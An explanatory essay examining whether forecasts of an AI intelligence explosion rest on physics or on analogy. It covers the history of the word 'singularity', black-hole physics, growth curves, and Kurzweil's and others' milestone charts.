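# Is the intelligence explosion a physical forecast or an analogy?

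## What would make an intelligence explosion a physical forecast?

An intelligence explosion is a predicted runaway process in which AI systems design better AI systems, with each improvement speeding up the next. The idea goes back to the 1960s, and its supporters have described it in terms from physics ever since. Some of them think that physics, or at least a measurable law of growth, supports the prediction. Critics reply that it has only the vocabulary of physics. To judge between them, we need to know which claim is at issue and what makes a claim about the future a physical forecast.

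The statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that if people can build a machine more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one more intelligent than itself, and so on, provided that every machine does what it is capable of.

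Good's passage contains no equation or rate. He did think it more probable than not that people would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but they did not. This counts against his timing of the first machine and does not show what would happen after one was built.

### Three senses of "singularity"

"Singularity", the other borrowed word, has a more complicated history. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Writers have since used the word for at least three different claims, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted into schools in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Chalmers associates these schools with Good, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil.

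I. J. Good used "intelligence explosion" to mean a runaway increase in machine intelligence. Chalmers considers this the core meaning of "singularity", whether or not anything goes to infinity.

Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, used "singularity" to mean a point beyond which prediction fails. He introduced the term in a 1983 article that compared the transition to superhuman intelligence with the centre of a black hole. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He was still willing to predict the approach to that point, and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

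The inventor Kurzweil represents the view that technology is steadily accelerating. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), Kurzweil predicts a singularity before the middle of this century, based on exponential trends in a number of high-tech fields.

These claims support one another less than the shared word suggests. The strong version of the acceleration view holds that technology is predictable because it follows smooth curves, whereas Vinge expects those curves to stop being useful. Many statements of the idea combine two senses. David Thorstad, a philosopher and critic of the hypothesis, describes it as a rapid growth of machine intelligence that results in a fundamental discontinuity in human history. The rapid growth is Good's runaway, and the discontinuity is close to Vinge's break. Evidence that AI is improving fast would bear on the growth but might not bear on the discontinuity.

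### Which fast curves reach infinity

Chalmers also identifies a very strict sense of "singularity", in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He illustrates it with a schedule that Yudkowsky published in 1996 and later marked as obsolete. Yudkowsky assumed that computing speed doubles after every two years of work by its designers, and that machines as able as humans take over the design. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the next three months. The table compares this schedule with two other kinds of fast growth, all starting from a value of 1.

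| Years elapsed | Exponential | Doubly exponential | Hyperbolic (the 1996 schedule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 128 | 4 |
| 3.9 | 14.9 | about 15,600 | 40 |
| 3.9999 | 16.0 | about 32,700 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | no finite value |
| 5 | 32 | about 2.1 billion | no meaning |

A quantity growing exponentially doubles in a fixed time, here one year. In doubly exponential growth, the number of doublings grows exponentially, here from one by the end of the first year to three by the end of the second and seven by the end of the third. Hyperbolic growth follows the form C/(T - t)^n, where t is time and T is a fixed date. In the table, C and T are both 4, and n is 1. The modelled quantity becomes infinite at T, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

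The doubling times shrink in both of the right-hand columns, but only one column reaches infinity, because only its doubling times add up to a finite total. Its doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, which sums to four years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year four. In the doubly exponential column, the first doubling takes 1 year, the second 0.585 and the third 0.415, and the later intervals shrink too slowly for their sum to have a limit. The value is enormous by year five but remains finite at every later date. Both curves are super-exponential, which means that each eventually overtakes every exponential.

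At year three the hyperbolic column is the lowest of the three, so a quantity can look unremarkable shortly before it grows without limit. The formula also gives values after year four. At year five it gives a computing speed of minus four, and a negative speed is a sign that the formula stopped describing computers some time earlier.

A plain exponential has no special date, so anyone who predicts a singularity from one has to get the date from elsewhere, usually from a threshold that the curve will cross. Chalmers reports that Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2030, depends on estimates of when engineers will be able to emulate a whole human brain.

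### Four kinds of support

Forecasters can back a claim about the future in four ways, listed here from the strongest to the weakest.

The first criterion is that the forecast can be derived from physical law. Anyone who knows the law of free fall can work out, without visiting the site, that a stone dropped from a 20-metre tower lands about two seconds later.

The next basis for a physical forecast is a mechanism with independently measured parameters. If a tap delivers ten litres a minute into a bucket, it will fill a 150-litre bath in fifteen minutes. There is no law of nature specific to taps or baths, but the cause is plain, and the flow rate and the bath's volume are both measured separately from the event they are used to predict.

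A curve fitted to past data is a weaker basis for a forecast. If a child has grown six centimetres a year since the age of four and is 138 centimetres tall at ten, a straight line fits the record perfectly but predicts a height of 2.58 metres at thirty, because it includes nothing about why children grow or why they stop. Philosophers call such models phenomenological. On a common definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, they represent a thing's observable properties and postulate no hidden mechanism. They can be very accurate within the range of the data.

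The last is analogy. Someone whose boots lasted five winters expects a new pair from the same maker to last as long, which is reasonable unless the maker has changed how the boots are made, for example by using a different glue.

This order is a rule of thumb. A curve with a century of steady data deserves more trust than a mechanism with guessed parameters. Some analogies are nearly as good as derivations, because the two systems follow the same equations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), engineers can predict the stresses in a planned structure from measurements on water in pipes, since the equations for twisting and for ideal fluid flow match.

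### When an analogy is evidence

The philosopher Mary Hesse supplied the usual vocabulary for sorting good analogies from bad ones, using terms that John Maynard Keynes had used in 1921. A standard example compares gas molecules with billiard balls. The positive analogy consists of the properties they share, such as mass. The negative analogy consists of known differences, such as the colours that only billiard balls have. The neutral analogy covers whatever is still unsettled, such as whether molecules present the same cross section to one another in a collision as billiard balls do. The neutral analogy is the useful part for research, because physicists can use it to decide what to measure. For the word "explosion", it includes whether each round of AI improvement yields enough to set off a larger one.

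Counting the similarities between two things does not tell us whether they will be alike in some further way. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", among swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", among line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so.

Hesse set three conditions for a sound argument from analogy in science. First, the two systems must share observable features. Second, in the better-known system, those features must be causally related to the feature that the argument infers in the other system. Third, the other system must not have been shown to lack anything essential to the better-known one. Physicists built the theory of heat conduction on an analogy with a flowing fluid, but the analogy failed the third condition once they discovered that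 heat, unlike fluid, is not conserved.

Her conditions are somewhat too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, and guessed that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. The guess was a good one, even though he knew of no causal link between the twelve features and attraction to pointed rods. He also wrote "Let the experiment be made," because he knew the guess still had to be tested.

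A good analogy is mostly a reason to take a hypothesis seriously. In the Bayesian account of evidence, an observation supports a hypothesis if learning it raises the hypothesis's probability. The similarities in an analogy are usually known already, so pointing them out adds no new evidence. The philosopher Paul Bartha concludes that an analogy can justify a non-negligible starting probability for a hypothesis, but that confirmation has to come from elsewhere. A few philosophers of physics defend an exception for laboratory stand-ins, such as fluid systems whose equations match those of black holes, because experiments on the stand-ins produce new data, but others dispute this exception.

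The analogies in Vinge's essay vary widely in quality. He likens the approaching singularity to the shock wave in a compressible flow, but he names no cause in computing that would correspond to the behaviour of the gas. His comparison with evolution is better. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, while people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argues that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds should open a similar gap over people. Faster search is a cause that connects the known case with the predicted one, so the argument is worth considering by Hesse's criteria, though it gives no rate or date. Vinge writes that for the months after the event, "I have only analogies to point to".

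### Five requirements

A forecast of an intelligence explosion must meet five requirements to count as physically grounded. The bath example meets all five, so the standard is not unusual.

1. A defined quantity. Something has to grow, and two observers have to be able to measure it and agree. Litres pass easily. Intelligence is much harder: Chalmers adopts, as a simplifying assumption, a measure that assigns a value to any system whatever, and he grants that someone might deny that one exists.

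2. A mechanism. Good names one, machines designing machines, but it is too coarse for a forecast. Recent authors divide it. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates feedback through software, through chip technology and through chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, because training a new model takes less time than building a factory. A forecaster has to specify which loops are running.

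3. Parameters measured independently. The strength of the feedback and the length of each round must come from somewhere other than the curve under prediction. The 1996 schedule fails here. Its two-year doubling time described the output of human engineers, and Yudkowsky simply assumed that the same figure would hold, in subjective time, for machines.

4. A range of validity. The bath calculation holds until the water reaches the rim. A growth equation needs a similar statement of where it stops applying, and an equation that ends in infinity needs it most.

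5. A prediction that could fail. There has to be some observation, specified in advance, that would count against the forecast.

Vinge was one of the few writers of the time who tried to meet the fifth requirement. He wrote that if the singularity was not going to happen, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because designers would be unable to automate their increasingly complex work. The result was hard to judge, because processor clock speeds stalled in the middle of that decade while the total computation a chip could perform kept climbing. Vinge had not specified which of the two he meant by performance, so he did not meet the first requirement and, as a result, failed to meet the fifth.

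### What physics permits and what it predicts

Physics often enters this debate only as a source of limits. Chalmers notes that if relativity and quantum mechanics are correct, or even if energy is merely finite, no quantity of this kind can keep doubling forever. This rules out a singularity in the strict sense, where the quantity becomes infinite. He adds that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits of information processing, so machines could far surpass brains before any limit stopped the growth. Both points are reasonable, but neither is a forecast, because a physical limit rules out some outcomes without determining which of the others will happen. The strength of steel, for example, permits many bridges that will never be built, since building one also depends on money, engineers and a decision to build.

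Equations, too, can show that something is possible without showing that it will happen. Philosophers of science call models used this way exploratory and say they offer "how-possibly" explanations. Early ecologists' predator-prey equations reproduced the way population growth speeds up and slows down, but they did not accurately describe any actual population. They were a starting point for better models. An equation in which machine intelligence runs away is also an exploratory model until someone measures its parameters. It proves that a runaway follows from certain assumptions, but those assumptions still need evidence.

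## What do the comparisons with black holes, the Big Bang and unified physics show?

The word "singularity" now suggests a comparison with black holes, and some writers draw conclusions about AI from it. The comparison was added after the first recorded use of the word for technology, which did not refer to physics.

### How the black hole came into it

Ulam (1958) reported the remark about an "essential singularity" in *John von Neumann*, an obituary tribute, in a passage on his friend's habits of conversation. The phrase referred to a point beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue, but Ulam did not explain it further. He was writing for mathematicians, who use "essential singularity" for a point near which a function takes almost every possible value over and over. A curve that climbs to infinity at a fixed date has a milder kind of singularity, called a pole.

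Nobody knows whether von Neumann meant "singularity" in its technical sense. But on the next page, Ulam likens von Neumann's way of forecasting political events to "analytic continuation", a method for extending a function beyond the region where it is known. A singularity can block that method, so the remark is most naturally read as a mathematical reference to a point past which extrapolation fails. Von Neumann probably didn't have black holes in mind, because he died in 1957 and physicists adopted that name only in the 1960s.

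Vinge made the black hole comparison in a 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes in its *Singularity* entry. He borrowed the idea of impenetrability from physics to describe a problem for writers like himself. Vinge said they could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. Anyone who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible. In a 2001 interview, which the dictionary also quotes, Vinge distinguished his idea from von Neumann's. Von Neumann thought progress would become unknowable because it was so advanced, while Vinge thought it would become unknowable because technology would create something smarter than people.

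Vinge's 1993 essay drops the black hole and keeps only the idea of a point where models fail. Later accounts put more physics into the comparison than he had. Wikipedia's *Technological singularity*, as it stood in 2014, credited him with an analogy to the failure of modern physics at a space-time singularity, but the *Omni* passage mentions no such failure. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) took from mathematics the idea of a place where some regularity is lost, though nothing there need become infinite. From physics he took the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is intrinsically less knowable. He suggests in the same notes that his evolutionary comparison may still be the closest.

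Kurzweil made the fullest case for the physical comparison in the epilogue of his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. His Singularity never reaches infinity, since he puts the capacity of the whole universe at about 10^90 calculations per second. He argues that a physicist's singularity does not reach infinity either, because quantum mechanics forbids infinite values, and that the interesting part of a black hole is its event horizon, a boundary that light cannot cross from the inside. He thinks human brains, which he rates at 10^16 to 10^19 calculations per second, face a similar boundary when they try to imagine a civilisation running at 10^60 in 2099. He concludes that his use of the word "singularity" is no less appropriate than the physicists' own.

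Kurzweil has since explained the metaphor in two ways. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) insisted that it refers to the event horizon and has nothing to do with infinity. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) traced the word to the infinitely dense point at a black hole's centre, where the normal laws break down, and reminded readers that "I use the term as a metaphor". Together, Vinge and Kurzweil borrow a hidden region, changed rules and a failure of known laws, which belong to different places in a black hole.

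### What general relativity predicts

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, describes gravity as a curvature of space and time. Its field equations fix how much curvature a given amount of matter and energy produces. In 1916 the astronomer Karl Schwarzschild published the solution for the space around a spherical mass M. It contains a critical distance, now known as the Schwarzschild radius:

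r_s = 2GM/c²

Here G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. For the Sun's mass of about 2 × 10^30 kilograms, the formula gives 2.95 kilometres, while the Sun's actual radius is about 700,000 kilometres. A body that shrinks inside its Schwarzschild radius becomes a black hole, with the event horizon at that radius.

One term in Schwarzschild's solution, 1/(1 - r_s/r), becomes infinite at the horizon. The infinity is an artefact of the coordinates, much as longitude is undefined at the North Pole although the ice there is ordinary. Nothing physical goes wrong at the horizon, though physicists disagreed about this for decades. In 1958, the year of Ulam's tribute, the physicist David Finkelstein published a description that stays finite at the horizon and shows that things can cross it in only one direction.

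The horizon is real, since nothing inside it can get out, but a traveller need not notice crossing it. The black hole in the middle of our galaxy has about four million times the Sun's mass, and at its horizon the pull on the traveller's head and feet would differ by roughly a ten-thousandth of the Earth's gravity.

At the centre of a black hole, where r = 0, the curvature is infinite, and no change of coordinates removes the infinity. Physicists measure this curvature with 12r_s²/r⁶, a quantity on which all observers agree. At the horizon it is finite, and smaller for larger black holes. For someone already inside the horizon, r = 0 is a moment in the future, so they cannot steer around it. In the galactic black hole, a traveller reaches it within about a minute of crossing the horizon, however they fire their rockets.

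Schwarzschild assumed a perfect sphere. In the early 1960s some physicists suspected that real, lumpy matter would miss the centre and so avoid the singularity. Roger Penrose proved in 1965 that irregularity does not prevent a singularity. He assumed that light rays never meet negative energy, so that gravity focuses them, and that the state of an infinitely extended space at one moment determines everything before and after it. He also assumed that the collapse has already produced a trapped surface, a closed surface from which even outward-directed light converges. It follows that at least one light ray cannot be continued beyond a finite stretch. The theorem does not show that the curvature becomes infinite where the ray ends, or what happens there.

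Stephen Hawking applied the same method to the expanding universe, tracing it back to the Big Bang, and in 1970 he and Penrose published a theorem that covers both black holes and the Big Bang. Their theorem needs a stronger assumption, roughly that gravity always attracts. Dark energy, which is now speeding up the universe's expansion, violates this assumption, and many cosmologists think a burst of very rapid expansion in the early universe did too. The case for a singularity at the Big Bang is therefore weaker than the case for one inside a black hole.

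### Why physicists expect a deeper theory

Many physicists read a singularity as a sign that general relativity no longer applies there. The theory ignores quantum effects, which should become important once the radius of curvature shrinks to about the Planck length, 1.6 × 10^-35 metres. We can therefore calculate that in a black hole with the mass of the Sun, general relativity should stop working roughly 10^-22 metres from the centre. A theory of quantum gravity must agree with general relativity wherever quantum effects are negligible, and with quantum physics wherever gravity is negligible. String theory and loop quantum gravity are candidates, but no experiment has confirmed either.

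The physicist Richard Jones gives an example from his own field in *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical*, a 2015 post on his blog Soft Machines. His colleague Sam Edwards described polymer molecules as worms that wiggle at every scale, however small. The equations produce infinities because they ignore the atoms in real polymers, which limit how small the wiggles can be. This did not trouble Edwards, since the theory worked very well at larger scales and he knew what it left out. Jones suspects that a similar graininess removes the infinities of fundamental physics, but nobody knows what theory would replace the current ones.

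The polymer example is the better guide to AI, because when a growth curve reaches infinity at some date, the model has usually left out something mundane, such as the supply of chips, electricity or money. Physicists infer that a unified theory is missing because two well-tested theories should both apply near a singularity but conflict there. We have no comparable pair of tested theories about intelligence. Computer chips also work at energies and densities where existing physics is well tested, so our ignorance of physics at the Planck scale is no reason to expect or doubt an intelligence explosion.

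### How much of the comparison carries over

Most people who use the comparison mean that prediction fails past a certain point. For a black hole, this follows from the field equations, which show that no signal from inside the horizon reaches an observer outside. The AI version relies instead on the claim that a less intelligent mind cannot foresee what a more intelligent one will do.

*15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) records a mailing-list debate with Vinge about that claim. Hal Finney discussed the common saying that people will be to such minds as insects are to people. He pointed out that butterflies avoid humans as they avoid other large animals, and that lice thrive on humans, though neither understands anything about human life. People might likewise get a few simple things right about minds far beyond their own. Vinge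 restated his position more modestly, as a prediction of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. The economist Robin Hanson replied that this seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

Hanson (1998) had already raised a more basic difficulty in *Re: The Singularity*. Forecasts always get harder the further ahead they reach. A real barrier would require a date beyond which they fail for some additional reason, and Vinge's argument doesn't give one.

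In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), Bostrom disliked the idea of a barrier because, if nothing about the later world could be known, nobody would have any reason to try to steer towards a good version of it. He thought some things could be known, for instance that a superintelligence would spread through space in a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. The comparison with a black hole is also weak because an observer who stays outside one never sees past the horizon, whereas people still around after an intelligence explosion would see what followed just by waiting.

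Some participants preferred "horizon" for this reason. Bostrom had suggested in 1997 that "singularity" should mean the extremely fast change itself and "the horizon" the limit of prediction. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, conceded that a person who became greater than human would see a horizon. He kept "singularity" because he expected a change as large as that from chimpanzee to human, perhaps too large for the person to remain the same person. The blog post *The event horizon is near* argues that a black hole's horizon fits well because it always appears further down to anyone falling in. The darkness does keep appearing to lie ahead, but the traveller crosses the actual horizon at a definite moment, so a limit that moves with the observer is more like the horizon seen from a ship.

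Physicists can also calculate a black hole's point of no return, its horizon, from its mass, which astronomers can work out from the orbits of nearby stars. The counterpart in AI would be a level of capability after which nobody could halt the process. Vinge argued in 1993 that the process could already not be stopped, because the advantages of automation are so compelling that a ban merely ensures that someone else gets there first. This may be true, but it is a claim about incentives. Governments can sometimes change incentives by treaty, but they cannot change the physics that determines a horizon.

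The first contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* objected that "a simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular, and that there are always such terms, such as glitches, power failures and hostile neighbours. The objection is sound for growth equations. The equation dA/dt = A² sends A to infinity at a definite date, but subtracting cA³ makes A level off at 1/c, however small the positive constant c is. The objection fails for black holes because of Penrose's theorem. Once a trapped surface has formed, and as long as his other assumptions hold, no pressure or irregularity can prevent a singularity. Nobody has proved an equivalent result for AI, which would have to show that no shortage, delay or human decision could stop a runaway once it had passed a certain stage.

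The breakdown of the old theory is the weakest part of the comparison. Physicists trust general relativity close to the point where it fails because they have tested it along the way. They used its equations for an expanding universe, together with nuclear physics, to calculate that about a quarter of ordinary matter should have turned into helium in the first few minutes after the Big Bang, and measurements agree. Vinge writes that our models must be discarded, but he does not say which models or name a quantity whose value would mark the failure. The need for a new theory is no stronger a parallel. A theory of quantum gravity has to reproduce two successful older theories, whereas a theory of the world after superintelligence would have little to constrain it beyond physical law and, as Bostrom suggests for a world of competing agents, economic rationality.

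### Two attempts to take the comparison literally

Frank Tipler, a physicist at Tulane University, proposed that intelligence will end in an actual space-time singularity. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), he argued that the universe will stop expanding and collapse to a final singularity, which he called the Omega Point, a name he took from the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. By then life, mostly in the form of machines, would have spread everywhere and would steer the collapse. A collapse that is faster in some directions than in others produces temperature differences, from which the machines could draw ever more energy. Computing would speed up so much that infinitely many calculations would fit in before the end. Yudkowsky's 1996 schedule similarly fits infinitely many doublings into four years, but Tipler proposed a physical process that might power his calculations.

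The argument requires a universe that recollapses and has no event horizons in its last stage, so that signals can cross the whole universe repeatedly and keep the machines in contact. In 1998 two teams of astronomers studying distant supernovae found that the expansion is speeding up. If dark energy stays constant, the universe will expand forever, with no final singularity. Tipler responded that intelligent life would cancel the acceleration by annihilating ordinary matter on a vast scale. This preserves the conclusion by assuming much more about what life will do. Results published in 2024 and 2025 by the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, a telescope survey in Arizona, hint that dark energy may be weakening, so recollapse is not entirely ruled out, though it would take far more than weakening to cause it.

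Even if Tipler's cosmology were right, the Omega Point would lie billions of years in the future. His theory assumes that life develops the necessary technology, so it cannot be evidence that AI will soon improve itself. In his 1993 essay, Vinge cites Tipler only once, in an aside about how long people might make the universe survive, and the citation is to an earlier book Tipler wrote with the cosmologist John Barrow.

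A contributor to an online forum proposed a second literal version. Because signals travel no faster than light, the contributor reasoned, they can cross a smaller, denser computer sooner. If engineers keep increasing the density, the machine eventually collapses into a black hole. The contributor concluded that the ultimate computer would resemble a small piece of the Big Bang and might even create new universes in which the growth could continue.

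The opening step is good physics, but to become a black hole, a one-kilogram computer would have to shrink to a Schwarzschild radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres, hundreds of billions of times smaller than a proton. The argument is also circular, because it assumes that the past trend towards faster and denser computing will continue all the way to that limit, which is what it needs to show.

Another participant objected that if the model breaks down at the singularity, it provides almost no evidence about what happens next, including any new universes. The participant also argued that if known physics explains both why the trend has held and where it should stop, the past record gives no reason to prefer unknown physics that would keep the trend going, because the record fits both explanations equally well.

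### Is the word only a label?

Supporters of the intelligence explosion can reply that none of this matters, because "singularity" is only a name. Good made his argument without mentioning black holes. Vinge (2010) restated his claim as the likelihood that people will create, or become, creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension, and that claim does not depend on general relativity. A reviewer in The New Republic's *The Prophet* complained that Kurzweil's term was "stolen from the spookiest frontiers of knowledge", but a badly chosen name does not show that the idea is wrong.

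This defence works for the core argument, but not for writers who draw conclusions from the comparison. In The Technium, an online book in progress, Kevin Kelly explains that nothing can be known about an object's future once it passes a certain point in a black hole, and he reports that Vinge applied this metaphor to technology. An essay from the Long Now Foundation claims that the metaphor "reveals properties that are hidden but essential" and answers the question of what happens if technology just keeps accelerating, but a metaphor cannot answer that question. A 2026 post in the newsletter Telling the Future is more careful, allowing that Vinge may not have intended a strict analogy, but it still asks whether we are reaching "that point of no return".

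Kurzweil was more hopeful in 2006. He argued that we can make meaningful statements about the world after the Singularity, just as physicists can work out what it is like inside an event horizon without seeing in. This argument fails Hesse's second condition, which requires a causal link between the shared features and the inferred one. Physicists can describe the inside of a black hole because the same field equations hold on both sides of the horizon. The Singularity has no such equations, so Kurzweil relies instead on his law of accelerating returns, a claimed regularity in the history of technology.

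He also wrongly describes the horizon as a place where densities are large enough to make it difficult to see past. A horizon does not require high density. The black hole in the galaxy M87 has about 6.5 billion times the mass of the Sun, but if that mass were spread evenly through a sphere the size of its horizon, it would be less dense than air.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, applied the black hole comparison to the present when he wrote in a June 2025 essay that AI had already passed the event horizon. He may have had good evidence that AI was advancing quickly, but the physics does not support his claim, because a traveller falling into a large black hole cannot detect the moment of crossing with any local measurement.

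## Does one law of acceleration run from the Big Bang to computers?

Kurzweil's case for a singularity depends more on his law of accelerating returns than on black holes. According to this law, evolution keeps speeding up and technology continues it. Others have looked for a law on the same scale in energy flows, entropy and lists of turning points. If any of them were right, an intelligence explosion might be the next stage of a process billions of years old, and we might be able to work out its date from the past.

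### Kurzweil's law

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) attributes the acceleration to positive feedback. Each stage of evolution produces more capable methods, which the next stage uses. Cells came first, then DNA, which recorded what had worked, and much later a species that could make tools. A single method, such as shrinking transistors, improves exponentially until it reaches its limits, and then another replaces it in what Kurzweil calls a paradigm shift. People also spend more on a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself increases.

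He turned this into a small model of computing. It assumes that computing power per dollar is proportional to what the world knows about building computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. These assumptions produce exponential growth. If spending also grows exponentially and speeds up the learning, growth becomes doubly exponential, but neither curve reaches infinity in a finite time.

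His best-known claim is that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001. We can nearly reproduce that figure by adding up ten decades of progress at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times the starting rate, which gives 20,460 years. But nobody can check the claim, because there is no way to measure a year of progress.

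The doubling time also cannot have been constant. Doubling every decade for a thousand years would multiply the rate by about 10^30, but Kurzweil says that a paradigm shift took a century or two in the year 1000 and takes a few years now, a speed-up of perhaps fifty times. He adds that the acceleration is itself accelerating, which removes the contradiction but means that the doubling time has to be fitted separately for each period.

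Kurzweil's evidence is stronger for computer hardware. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. If that acceleration had continued, the doubling time would now be well under a year. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI measured a similar quantity for 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, and found that it doubled about every two and a half years. Exponential growth in computing has lasted more than a century and survived several changes of technology, but it does not seem to have kept accelerating. Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, comes from projecting this hardware trend.

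### The chart of milestones

To show that the acceleration is much older than computers, Kurzweil published charts of turning points in cosmic, biological and human history. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how long the next one took to follow. On the log-log version, each step along either axis multiplies the time by ten, and the points lie close to a straight line from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet.

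Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, compiled the data for one version. He consulted books on astronomy and human origins, an encyclopaedia, a museum timeline and a Nobel laureate in chemistry, and merged their suggestions into 28 "canonical milestones". Kurzweil left out the Big Bang and kept the other 27, which include the first flowering plants, 139 million years ago, and agriculture, 11,000 years ago. Some milestones combine several events under a single date, such as the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War and Sputnik.

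The Russian physicist Alexander Panov made a similar list at about the same time. His 20 "phase transitions" begin with the origin of life and end with the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. He calculated that the intervals between them would shrink to nothing in 2004.

Both lists appear in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, where Korotayev (2018) fits them with one formula. For the Modis list it is

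y = 2.054/(2029 - t)

where y is the number of turning points per year and t is the date. Two hundred years before 2029, turning points should come about once a century, and two thousand years before it, about once a millennium. The growth is therefore hyperbolic, although Kurzweil calls it exponential. Panov's list gives almost the same formula, with a singularity in 2027.

Taken literally, the formula makes a testable prediction. The last milestone on Modis's original list, the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, dates from 1995. The next should have come in about 2012, then 2020, 2024 and 2026, with infinitely many more before 2029. Modis's updated list has only one after 1995, the arrival of AI in 2023. But no rule determines what counts as a milestone, so someone else might add the smartphone and the mRNA vaccine to make the formula fit.

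Korotayev does not expect the formula to hold until 2029 either. He notes that world population followed a hyperbola of the same form until about 1970 and then departed from it. He takes the dates as a sign that the long acceleration is ending, and thinks the slowdown began decades ago.

Modis also expects a slowdown. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, defines the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumes that all his milestones are equally important. It follows that

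added complexity = constant/time to the next milestone

so his measure of complexity is just the gap between events turned upside down. To these values he fits a bell-shaped curve, which peaks at about the present. It puts the next milestone around 2050 to 2052 and the one after that around 2085 to 2092. He had earlier expected a milestone in about 2033, with AI as one candidate, and he counts AI as having arrived ten years early.

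These dates are more specific than most in this debate, but someone still has to decide in hindsight what counts as a milestone. The shape of the curve is also an assumption. Modis says everything before the Renaissance follows a pure exponential, so the peak depends on about half a dozen recent points, which he fits with three adjustable constants.

### A straight line from selection alone

The main objection to milestone charts is that a straight line may reflect how people choose events, whatever happened in history. Suppose an author writing in 2000 picks three events from every tenfold span of the past, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Their ages will be 10, 22, 46, 100, 215, 464 and 1,000 years, and so on. The gap after the 1,000-year-old event is 536 years, or 54% of its age. The gap after the 464-year-old event is 249 years, which is again 54%. For k events per tenfold span,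 the rule is

gap/age = 1 - 10^(-1/k)

which gives 68% for two events and 44% for four. The age itself has dropped out of the formula, so the gap is always the same fraction of the age, and on a log-log chart that is a straight line.

It is also a hyperbola, because the number of events per year equals a constant divided by their age. The formula reaches infinity at age zero. The author counted ages back from 2000, so the singularity falls in that year, and the same method used in 1500 would have put it in 1500.

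The real lists come close to this pattern. The table counts their events by age, using the dates Korotayev reprints and the midpoint where Panov gives a range.

| Years before 2000 | Events in the Modis list | Events in the Panov list |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 3 | 2 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 3 | 3 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 4 | 3 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 2 | 2 |
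| 10 million to 100 million | 3 | 2 |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 3 | 2 |
| 1 billion to 10 billion | 4 | 2 |

Each list also has one event from the ten years before 2000. In the Modis list, the gap after an event averages 54% of that event's age, the same as in the invented example.

Panov first presented his results in November 2003 and put the singularity in 2004. Korotayev's dates for it fall a little after the lists were compiled, partly because of the lists' last entries. The final gap in Modis's list, from 1950 to 1995, is 90% of the earlier event's age if we count back from 2000. If we count back from 2029, it is 57%, which fits the pattern.

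Korotayev reports that his formulas explain 99.9% of the variation in both series, but this fit is less impressive than it looks. Individual gaps in the Modis list typically differ from the line by about a quarter. Errors of that size barely lower the percentage because the gaps range from 45 years to six billion years.

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggests why someone might choose events this way. He lists events from the spread of modern humans out of Africa to the personal computer. The intervals between them halve each time, so the events converge on 2040. He then warns readers to be careful with the list, because he may have noticed the patterns that suited him. He was born in 1963, would like to witness the convergence and shouldn't expect to live long past 2040.

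Schmidhuber imagines historians in 1525 making the same mistake. They would date Western book printing to about 1444, the rediscovery of America to 48 years later and the Reformation to 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, the dates would converge on 1540. He suspects that both individuals and societies give equal amounts of memory to spans of time that get exponentially longer the further back they lie.

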